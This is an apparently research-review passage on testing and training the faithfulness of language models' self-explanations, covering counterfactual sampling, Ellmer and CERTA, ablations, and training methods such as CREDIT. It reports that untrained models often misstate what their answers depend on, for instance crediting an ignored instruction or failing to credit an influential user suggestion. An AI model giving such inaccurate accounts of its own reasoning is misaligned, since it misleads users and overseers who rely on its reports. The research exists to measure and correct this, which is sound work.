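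A researcher can estimate the chance for one text from a batch of candidates. If $C$ of $N$ candidates are valid, the chance that a random selection of $K$ includes at least one valid candidate is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-C}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses this formula for correct answers to problems in mathematics and other fields, with 1,024 samples per question. If 6 of 20 candidates are valid, the estimated chance of getting at least one valid candidate in five tries is 87 per cent.

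The check can make mistakes because identical prompts can produce different outputs, as *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also notes. Testing more candidates makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Suppose the baseline flip rate is 5 per cent and none of nine candidates has any real effect. If the researcher checks each candidate once, there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Requiring two flips out of three checks lowers this to about 6 per cent. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) similarly uses the majority of three answers to each counterfactual in some of its experiments.

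Randl and colleagues report that sampling and checking was 16 times faster than SHAP on average, but SHAP scores every feature, while a counterfactual gives one edit that changes the answer. The saving should depend on the length of the input. For a loan application with four fields and a success rate of 30 per cent, the researcher would need about seven requests on average, counting both the suggestions and the checks. An exact Shapley calculation would need 16 requests to score all four fields, if the model's answers are consistent.

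### What a valid counterfactual shows

Madsen and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if the model changes its answer when given it in a fresh context. This definition fairly captures the claim being tested, that this input would get a different answer. But if the researcher discards every counterfactual that fails this test, all the remaining ones count as faithful, even if the model was guessing. The success rate before filtering is the better measure of how well the model can predict its own answers.

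A valid counterfactual shows that the whole edit is enough to change the answer, so at least one of the changed features must matter, but it doesn't show which. To find out, a researcher can undo one change at a time. In the invented loan example, changing income and debt together reduces rejections from 95 to 35 per cent. Restoring the original income raises them to 90 per cent, while restoring the original debt raises them only to 40 per cent, so the edit to debt was barely needed.

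Models often change more of the input than they need to. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* compared counterfactuals from an open request with those from a request for the smallest possible change. In one example, a model predicts an income below $50,000 for a 65-year-old with a sixth-grade education. An open request might produce a 35-year-old with a bachelor's degree, which changes both facts substantially. A request for a minimal edit might change only the age, to 55. The models' edits usually flipped the prediction under the open request but were much larger than necessary. When asked for minimal edits, the models often changed too little to flip it.

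A counterfactual also gives no information about the features it doesn't change. If raising the income is enough for approval, changing the postcode may be enough too. Sampled counterfactuals could reveal both, but counting how often each field is changed in the valid ones would distort their relative importance. Suppose that 90 of 100 candidates change only the income and 10 change only the postcode, and that these edits succeed 60 and 50 per cent of the time. The valid counterfactuals then include 54 changes of income and 5 of postcode. Income looks about eleven times as important, mainly because the model suggested changing it more often. The success rates are a fairer comparison, although ten tries give only a rough estimate for postcode.

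Counterfactuals and importance scores from the same model often involve different features. Teofili and colleagues calculated what share of the features changed in a model's counterfactual were also among those it had scored highest. The average share ranged from 1 to 45 per cent for whole fields, depending on the model and the prompt, and never exceeded 5 per cent for single words. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model's valid counterfactuals confirm its importance scores.

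### Testing only the features that models name

Teofili and colleagues propose Ellmer, a method that produces importance scores directly. It uses self-explanations to choose a small set of features, then measures how changing those features affects the answer. The features are either the fields of the two records to be matched or the words in those fields.

1. Ask for importance scores with the zero-shot prompt, the chain-of-thought prompt and the prompt with solved examples. Take the $k$ highest-scoring features from each reply. For fields, $k$ is half of the total, and for words it is five.
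2. Count how many of the three lists include each feature, and keep the $k$ most frequent.
3. Add up the importance scores of these features. If the sum is below 0.5, increase $k$ until the sum is high enough or the set includes every feature.
4. Run a perturbation method, meaning one that changes the input and watches the answer, but allow it to change only the features in the set.

Suppose one record lists a Nikon D850 camera with a full-frame CMOS sensor, and the other lists a Nikon D750 with a CMOS sensor. The model replies that they don't match. Each record has a model name and a sensor, making four fields in total, so $k$ is 2. If two prompts give the highest scores to the two model names, and the third gives them to the D850's name and sensor, the model names win the vote. In an example from Teofili and colleagues, the model names have scores of 0.6 and 0.7. Their sum is well above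 0.5, so the perturbation method would leave the sensors unchanged.

The threshold is a weak safeguard. The four scores in that example add up to 1.51, so they are not shares of a fixed total. A model that scores every feature highly will pass the threshold with almost any set of features. Teofili and colleagues chose 0.5 because it gave the best balance of quality and efficiency in their experiments.

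For the last step, they tried two perturbation methods that produce importance scores: Lemon, a version of LIME for pairs of records, and CERTA, which copies in values from other records. To explain why the D850 doesn't match the D750, CERTA looks for a third record that the model does match with the D750. It copies fields from this record into the D850's record until the model's answer flips, then repeats the procedure with other records. A field's score is the share of flips in which that field was changed. This share is a better guide to importance than the counts from sampled counterfactuals, because the program, not the model, chooses the changes. Within Ellmer, though, the fields the program may change still depend on the model's preferences.

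Narrowing the set of fields saves queries because each additional field doubles the number of possible combinations. Two records with seven fields each have 14 fields in total, which a program can change in 16,384 combinations, while seven fields allow only 128. Neither method tries every combination, but both have far fewer to search with a smaller set.

### Ablation results and cost

Teofili and colleagues tested the scores with a version of the deletion curve. For every pair of records in a dataset, they removed between 10 and 90 per cent of the features, starting with the highest-scoring. After each removal they measured the model's F1 score, which combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches found. As before, a lower area under the curve is better. These are the averages for whole fields over ten datasets. The first column gives the range over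 the three prompts.

| Model | Self-explanations | Lemon | Ellmer with Lemon | CERTA | Ellmer with CERTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 to 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 0.18 to 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

For words, self-explanations averaged 0.13 to 0.29, and the other methods again stayed at or below 0.10. Some of the published figures for words look like copying errors. For the perturbation methods and Ellmer, Llama's figures for words are identical to its figures for fields on every dataset, and ChatGPT-5's figures for words are identical to Claude's for fields. ChatGPT-5's results for fields and Claude's for words show the same gap between self-explanations and the other methods, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the suspect figures.

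Much of the gap in the averages comes from the one artificial dataset, which has 105 fields per record. Self-explanations for whole fields scored between 0.39 and 0.78 on it. The perturbation methods and Ellmer also did worse there, scoring between 0.12 and 0.37. Without this dataset, ChatGPT-5's self-explanations from the prompt with solved examples average 0.09, compared with 0.05 for Lemon and 0.01 for CERTA. With ordinary records and a good prompt, then, self-explanations came fairly close to Lemon, though not to CERTA.

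The perturbation methods have the same built-in advantage here as MExGen did in its comparison. The F1 score also normally compares answers with the true labels, so an ablation that turns a wrong answer into a right one raises the score, which would make a good explanation of a mistake look bad. Under two of the three prompts, Claude's self-explanations scored far worse on pairs that it had judged wrongly, by 0.47 and 0.48. The F1 score is probably not the only cause, since it should have penalised the perturbation methods too, and they showed almost no difference between right and wrong answers.

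Ellmer's main benefit is that it uses fewer tokens than the full perturbation methods. Teofili and colleagues report roughly 10 to 100 times fewer in their results, but only up to about 10 times fewer in their abstract. The full methods had a small but statistically significant advantage in quality, and plain self-explanations used clearly fewer tokens than either.

The experiments do not show how much the self-explanations contribute to this result. Ellmer keeps at least half of the fields, and a perturbation method might do nearly as well with half of the fields chosen at random. Running the method on random sets of the same size would answer this question, but Teofili and colleagues do not report doing so.

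### When words and fields disagree

Whether the researcher asks about words or fields can change which parts of a record Ellmer tests. A model's scores for words have almost no correlation with its scores for fields, so Ellmer might test the title if the researcher asked about fields, but none of the title's words if the researcher asked about words.

Some of this disagreement may arise because Teofili and colleagues averaged the word scores within each field when comparing the scores. Suppose a title has ten words, one scoring 0.9 and the others 0. The title's average is 0.09, so a one-word brand field with a score of 0.2 would rank higher, even though the model gave its top score to a word in the title. Comparing the highest word score in each field would avoid this. Agreement between word and field scores was also modest for the perturbation methods, though it was consistently positive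 and generally better than for self-explanations. A researcher who needs field scores should therefore ask the model for them directly rather than derive them from word scores.

### Features that no explanation names

Ellmer's three votes come from different prompts at temperature 0, not from repeated samples of one prompt, so they show some effects of wording but not the variation between samples. Teofili and colleagues found that adding more prompts brought no significant improvement, but they did not test repeated sampling at a higher temperature.

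If someone used sampled explanations to choose which features to test, a majority vote might be the wrong way to combine them. A feature that only a few replies name should get a low importance score, but it may still be worth testing. Testing a wrong candidate takes only a few queries, while a feature that is missed may never be found. Suppose postcode appears in 10 per cent of the loan model's replies. Twenty replies would have an 88 per cent chance of including it at least once, but a majority vote would then discard it. Keeping every feature that any reply names would be safer, as long as there are enough queries to test them all.

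Features that no reply names are harder to catch. If every prompt leads the model to cite income and debt, Ellmer will test only those two fields. The tests would show that debt matters much less than the replies suggest, but they would not measure the effect of the postcode. The threshold wouldn't help, because the model's scores for income and debt would easily exceed 0.5. Ellmer's results were close to those of the full methods, so such omissions probably had little effect on these datasets. The risk is greater when a decision depends on a feature the model rarely mentions.

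A researcher can detect many of these omissions with one extra test, which keeps the named fields fixed and changes all the others together. In the loan example, changing tenure and postcode together reduces rejections from 95 to 40 per cent, so at least one of them must matter. If there are many unnamed fields, the researcher can repeatedly split them in half and test each half, which finds a single influential field among 16 in four rounds.

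This test can still miss a field that is redundant with a named one, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that none of the unnamed fields matters. Changing many fields at once can also produce an implausible application, so a changed answer is a reason to test the unnamed fields separately.

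## Training models to report what their answers depend on

Unlike more sampling, training can correct a bias that every explanation shares, because it changes the model that writes the explanations. Researchers first measure what the model's answers depend on, then adjust its parameters until its explanations match the measurements.

### The recipe

1. Answer. Record the model's decision on an application, for example a rejection.
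2. Ablate. Remove or change an input, such as the postcode, and ask for the decision again.
3. Label. Write the report that the result supports, such as "the postcode changed this decision".
4. Fine-tune. Train the model further so that it gives this report when asked.

A program can repeat these steps on thousands of inputs without a person judging which inputs matter. After training, each report takes one request and no ablation.

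The simplest form of the fourth step minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(E_q \mid q)\big]$$

where $q$ is a question about the effect of an input and $E_q$ is the report that the ablation supports. The loss is low when the model gives the right reports a high probability. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used it with multiple-choice exam questions that included a hint, such as "The answer is B". The model learned to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the answer would then be.

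Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models to name the most influential word in a text. They chose the target word by occlusion, replacing each word in turn with a redaction marker and selecting the one whose removal most lowered the probability of the original answer. They also trained separate models to redact this word, or to replace it with one that pointed to a different answer.

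The CREDIT method covers information that accompanies a question and points to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a search result. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked the model each question once with the information and four times without it. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave a different answer with it, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without it. They dropped cases where the model gave the suggested answer with the information and exactly twice without it. They then rewrote only the last line of the model's original response to credit the information if it was influential and to read "none" otherwise, and trained the model on the edited responses.

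*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for reports that match its measured behaviour. One of the nine question forms divides a prompt into three components and asks which one, if removed, would most change the answer. The correct choice is the component whose removal flips the answer most often over repeated samples.

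Admoni and colleagues collected 428,000 explanations for 85,000 decisions, about five for each, and scored each explanation by how well the words that influenced it matched the words that influenced the answer. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the highest-scoring explanation for each decision more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one.

### How untrained models do

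Without this training, a model may name the most conspicuous part of a prompt even when that part has no effect. Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 how many hours two people would need for a jigsaw puzzle, and added an instruction to give a number smaller than the calculated one. The model ignored the instruction and gave the correct answer, one hour, in all five samples. When asked which part of the prompt mattered most, it chose the instruction, but removing the instruction changed none of the answers, while removing the requirement to answer in hours changed all five.

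Zeng and colleagues compare models by subtracting a simple rule's score from each model's score. Without this subtraction, a model whose answers flip in only 5 per cent of cases could score 0.95 by always predicting "no flip". The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, beat the rule by an average of 0.147. The largest possible margin is one minus the rule's score, so the shortfall is smaller than Zeng and colleagues suggest when they describe the result as far from a ceiling of 1.

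Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models that had not been trained to report what their answers depend on, using questions that included a user's suggestion. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of non-influential suggestions that it doesn't credit. A model that always credits the suggestion, never credits it or guesses at random would score 0.50. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

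Nine of the models credited only 1 to 31 per cent of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71 per cent, but also 65 per cent of the non-influential ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53. GPT-5.5 credited 55 and 23 per cent respectively, for a balanced accuracy of 0.66. Spelling out the criterion in the prompt didn't solve the problem for the open models. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose only from 0.49 to 0.51, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 0.80 to 0.72.

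### What training improves

CREDIT raised balanced accuracy for all four models that Zhou and colleagues trained. The last two columns include only answers that agreed with the user's suggestion.

| Model | All answers, before | All answers, after | Agreeing answers, before | Agreeing answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
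| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, Qwen) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, Llama) | 0.62 | 0.85 | – | – |

Answers that agree with the suggestion are the better test, because a rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores 0.76 to 0.89 over all answers without any knowledge of the model, but exactly 0.50 among agreeing answers. The trained models must therefore have learned something more than matching.

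Two control experiments with Qwen3-8B help identify the cause of the gain. Training on shuffled labels left balanced accuracy at 0.50, so learning the format of the statement wasn't enough. The other control trained the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning instead of its final line. Balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final line, which is the part a user reads.

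Doi and colleagues trained two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to explain their answers on three tasks: classifying the sentiment of tweets, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting news by topic. They measured faithfulness as the share of answers that change when the input is edited as the explanation indicates. Training raised this score in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and explanation format. When the 7B model explained its answers by naming single words, the score rose from 12.0 to 30.0 per cent on tweets and from 19.9 to 45.7 per cent on sentence pairs, but fell from 24.8 to 19.9 per cent on news. Training the models on correct classifications instead gave much less consistent gains, so practice at the tasks doesn't account for the improvement.

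The trained 7B model scored 30 per cent, close to the 34.2 per cent that its training labels scored on a sample of tweets. Both scores are low because removing one word often changes nothing, however well someone chooses it.

The gains from Admoni and colleagues' method were smaller. For Llama-3.1-8B on commonsense questions, with LIME as the measure of influence, the average correlation between words' influence on the answer and their influence on the explanation rose from 0.182 to 0.206. LIME measures here how much a word influenced the explanation's text, so a higher correlation doesn't mean that the explanation names the influential words. Fine-tuning on the best explanations alone, without the worst ones for contrast, lowered the average to 0.107.

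### How far the gains carry over

Zhou and colleagues trained models on user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. Qwen3-8B also improved on types of information absent from training. Its score rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for tags attached to the question and from 0.68 to 0.79 for claims of expertise, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 for notes in the system prompt. Rewording the templates also reduced the gains on new types, to only 0.04 for the tags.

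Training on too few types of input can make reports worse. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions, its score for tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53. It had apparently learned that the only possible reports were "your suggested answer" and "none". A loan model trained only on income and postcode might similarly stop reporting debt.

Prompts with two conflicting sources were harder too. Training on single-source prompts raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on these prompts from 0.64 to 0.75. But when the influential source was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen models credited it in only 8 to 9 per cent of cases.

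Doi and colleagues found that training a model on one explanation format could improve its explanations in others. On tweets, the 13B model trained to name important words also became better at redacting them and at writing counterfactuals. Transfer to new tasks was more limited. Training the same model to name important words in tweets raised its score by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news, while training on redactions or counterfactuals gave no reliable gain on new tasks.

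Zeng and colleagues found that training on a mixture of question forms improved the overall performance of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on held-out datasets. Training on a single form often helped with others, but unevenly. When they trained models only to predict how a change would affect a long conversation, Llama and GPT-OSS got better at single-prompt questions but Qwen got worse. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data as the reinforcement learning didn't carry over robustly to other question forms.

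The gains Admoni and colleagues got from training carried over to new sets of questions but not to new measures of influence. Training Llama-3.1-8B on commonsense questions raised its average correlation on a different set from 0.195 to 0.216. But training with a gradient-based measure barely changed the LIME score on commonsense questions, which rounded to 0.177 both before and after.

They describe the two measures as agreeing moderately on which explanations are best. The measures chose the same top explanation in about 20 per cent of cases, and their top threes overlapped by about 60 per cent. Two random rankings of five explanations would share the top one 20 per cent of the time and have an average top-three overlap of 60 per cent. If the reported overlap is also an average, the measures agreed no better than chance, and there is little reason to expect that training towards one would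 improve the other.

### Self-knowledge or general regularities

A trained model could give accurate reports without special access to its own processing. It might learn that emotional words usually determine the sentiment of a tweet, or that hints usually matter more on hard questions. A second model trained on the same measurements could learn these patterns too. Researchers therefore compare how well the two models predict the first model's behaviour.

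Li and colleagues made this comparison in both directions. Exact match requires predicting both whether the answer changes and what it becomes, while the F1 score covers only whether it changes.

| Model whose answers are predicted | Model making the predictions | Exact match | F1 for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5% |
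| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 63.8% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 56.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 8.1% | 33.4% |

The exact match of 8.9 per cent for untrained Qwen may be too low. The model predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time, and it gave the right letter for 96.4 per cent of the questions where the answer stayed the same. Together with its overall accuracy on the letter, these figures imply an exact match of at least 19 per cent, so the F1 score is a more reliable measure of the gain from training.

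Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings. The advantage was large for Qwen, but for Llama it was only about three points when predicting whether the answer would change.

A simpler form of self-knowledge could explain much of this advantage. To predict its answer without the hint, a model can work out the question again and compare the result with the hint. It will tend to make the same mistakes as before, while another model makes different ones. This requires knowledge of the exam subject but no record of how the hint affected the original answer.

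Li and colleagues also trained models to describe what activates particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, but Qwen3-8B did worse. Similarity between the networks seems to matter more than being the same model. However, the researchers inserted the patterns directly into the explaining model, unlike in the hint experiment, which used only text. A model with a different internal format therefore had an obvious disadvantage.

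Zeng and colleagues found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own behaviour. After training, Qwen could predict flip rates for Llama's answers better than Llama could. An advantage did appear in the comparison between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They concluded that general ability matters at least as much as whether a model is reporting on itself. The edits in this study were more varied than the hints in the other study, so working out one exam answer afresh may have been less useful.

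Doi and colleagues argue that the trained model doesn't follow a fixed rule when it gives one-word explanations, because it chose different kinds of words for different tasks, such as "hate" and "love" for tweets and "Iraq" and "Google" for news. But any competent reader would choose such words, so a general sense of what matters in each task could produce the same pattern. Training a second model on the same labels would be a stronger test.

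Zhou and colleagues do not claim that CREDIT involves introspection. It erred more often when the model's knowledge was uncertain, which suggests that the model may partly use uncertainty as a cue. CREDIT still did better than asking the untrained model whether it knew the answer, so its reports don't depend on uncertainty alone.

A model that assesses loan applications can accurately report what its decisions depend on by learning which inputs usually matter. If ablations show that it often depends on the postcode, training can teach it to report the postcode without giving it any access to its own processing. Its reports are then most likely to be wrong for unusual applications, or after an update changes how the model decides.

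### Faults in the labels

A model trained on labels from ablations also learns the errors in those labels. When the important words in a text are redundant, removing one word at a time can make an unimportant word appear important instead, and the model would learn to name that word. Testing its reports with the same single-word removals wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the test would make the same error.

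CREDIT's rule has a related weakness because it uses only one answer with the information present. Suppose a suggestion has no effect, and the model gives the suggested answer 25 per cent of the time with or without it. When the model happens to give that answer, the chance that at most one of the four further answers matches is

$$0.75^4 + 4 \times 0.25 \times 0.75^3 \approx 0.74$$

In 74 per cent of such cases, the rule would count a useless suggestion as influential. Sampling several answers with the suggestion present and comparing the two rates would avoid this. The problem may be uncommon in practice, since human annotators questioned only 8 of the 100 labels they checked among the trained model's errors.

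The rule also treats an answer as independent of the suggestion if the model would have given it anyway, even if the suggestion made the model more certain. It does the same when the suggestion leads the model to give a different answer. "None" therefore has a narrower meaning than a user might assume.

Training can also change the decisions that the labels describe. Li and colleagues avoid this by keeping the original model fixed and training a copy to explain it. Zeng and colleagues mostly used labels from before training, and found no significant difference when they periodically replaced those labels.

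### Stability after training

The main results of the five studies don't show how well repeated explanations of the same answer agree after training. Doi and colleagues ran their models once at temperature 0, so their results can't show this. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with three random seeds and got balanced accuracies of 0.86, 0.87 and 0.90, but models with similar accuracies can still give different reports on individual questions.

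Admoni and colleagues came closest, because they sampled five explanations per answer before and after training. They scored each explanation on how well it matched the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on commonsense questions, the average gap between the best and worst of the five scores hardly changed, from 0.263 before training to 0.256 after. Explanations that name different words could still get similar scores.

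The error rate limits how unstable CREDIT's reports can be. The trained Qwen3-8B made errors in 339 of 2,121 cases, or 16 per cent. Two reports sampled independently on the same fixed answer, each either "credited" or "not credited", would disagree in at most $2 \times 0.16 \times 0.84 \approx 27$ per cent of cases on average. The disagreement rate could be as low as zero if the model always repeats the same mistakes. A majority vote over repeated reports could help only if the disagreement rate is well above zero.

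The model often drafts a statement in its reasoning before writing the final one. Among responses with a draft, the final statement contradicted it in 2 per cent before training and 26 per cent after. CREDIT rewrites only the final statement, so the model can still draft statements as it did before training, and explanations collected from the reasoning may give different importance scores.
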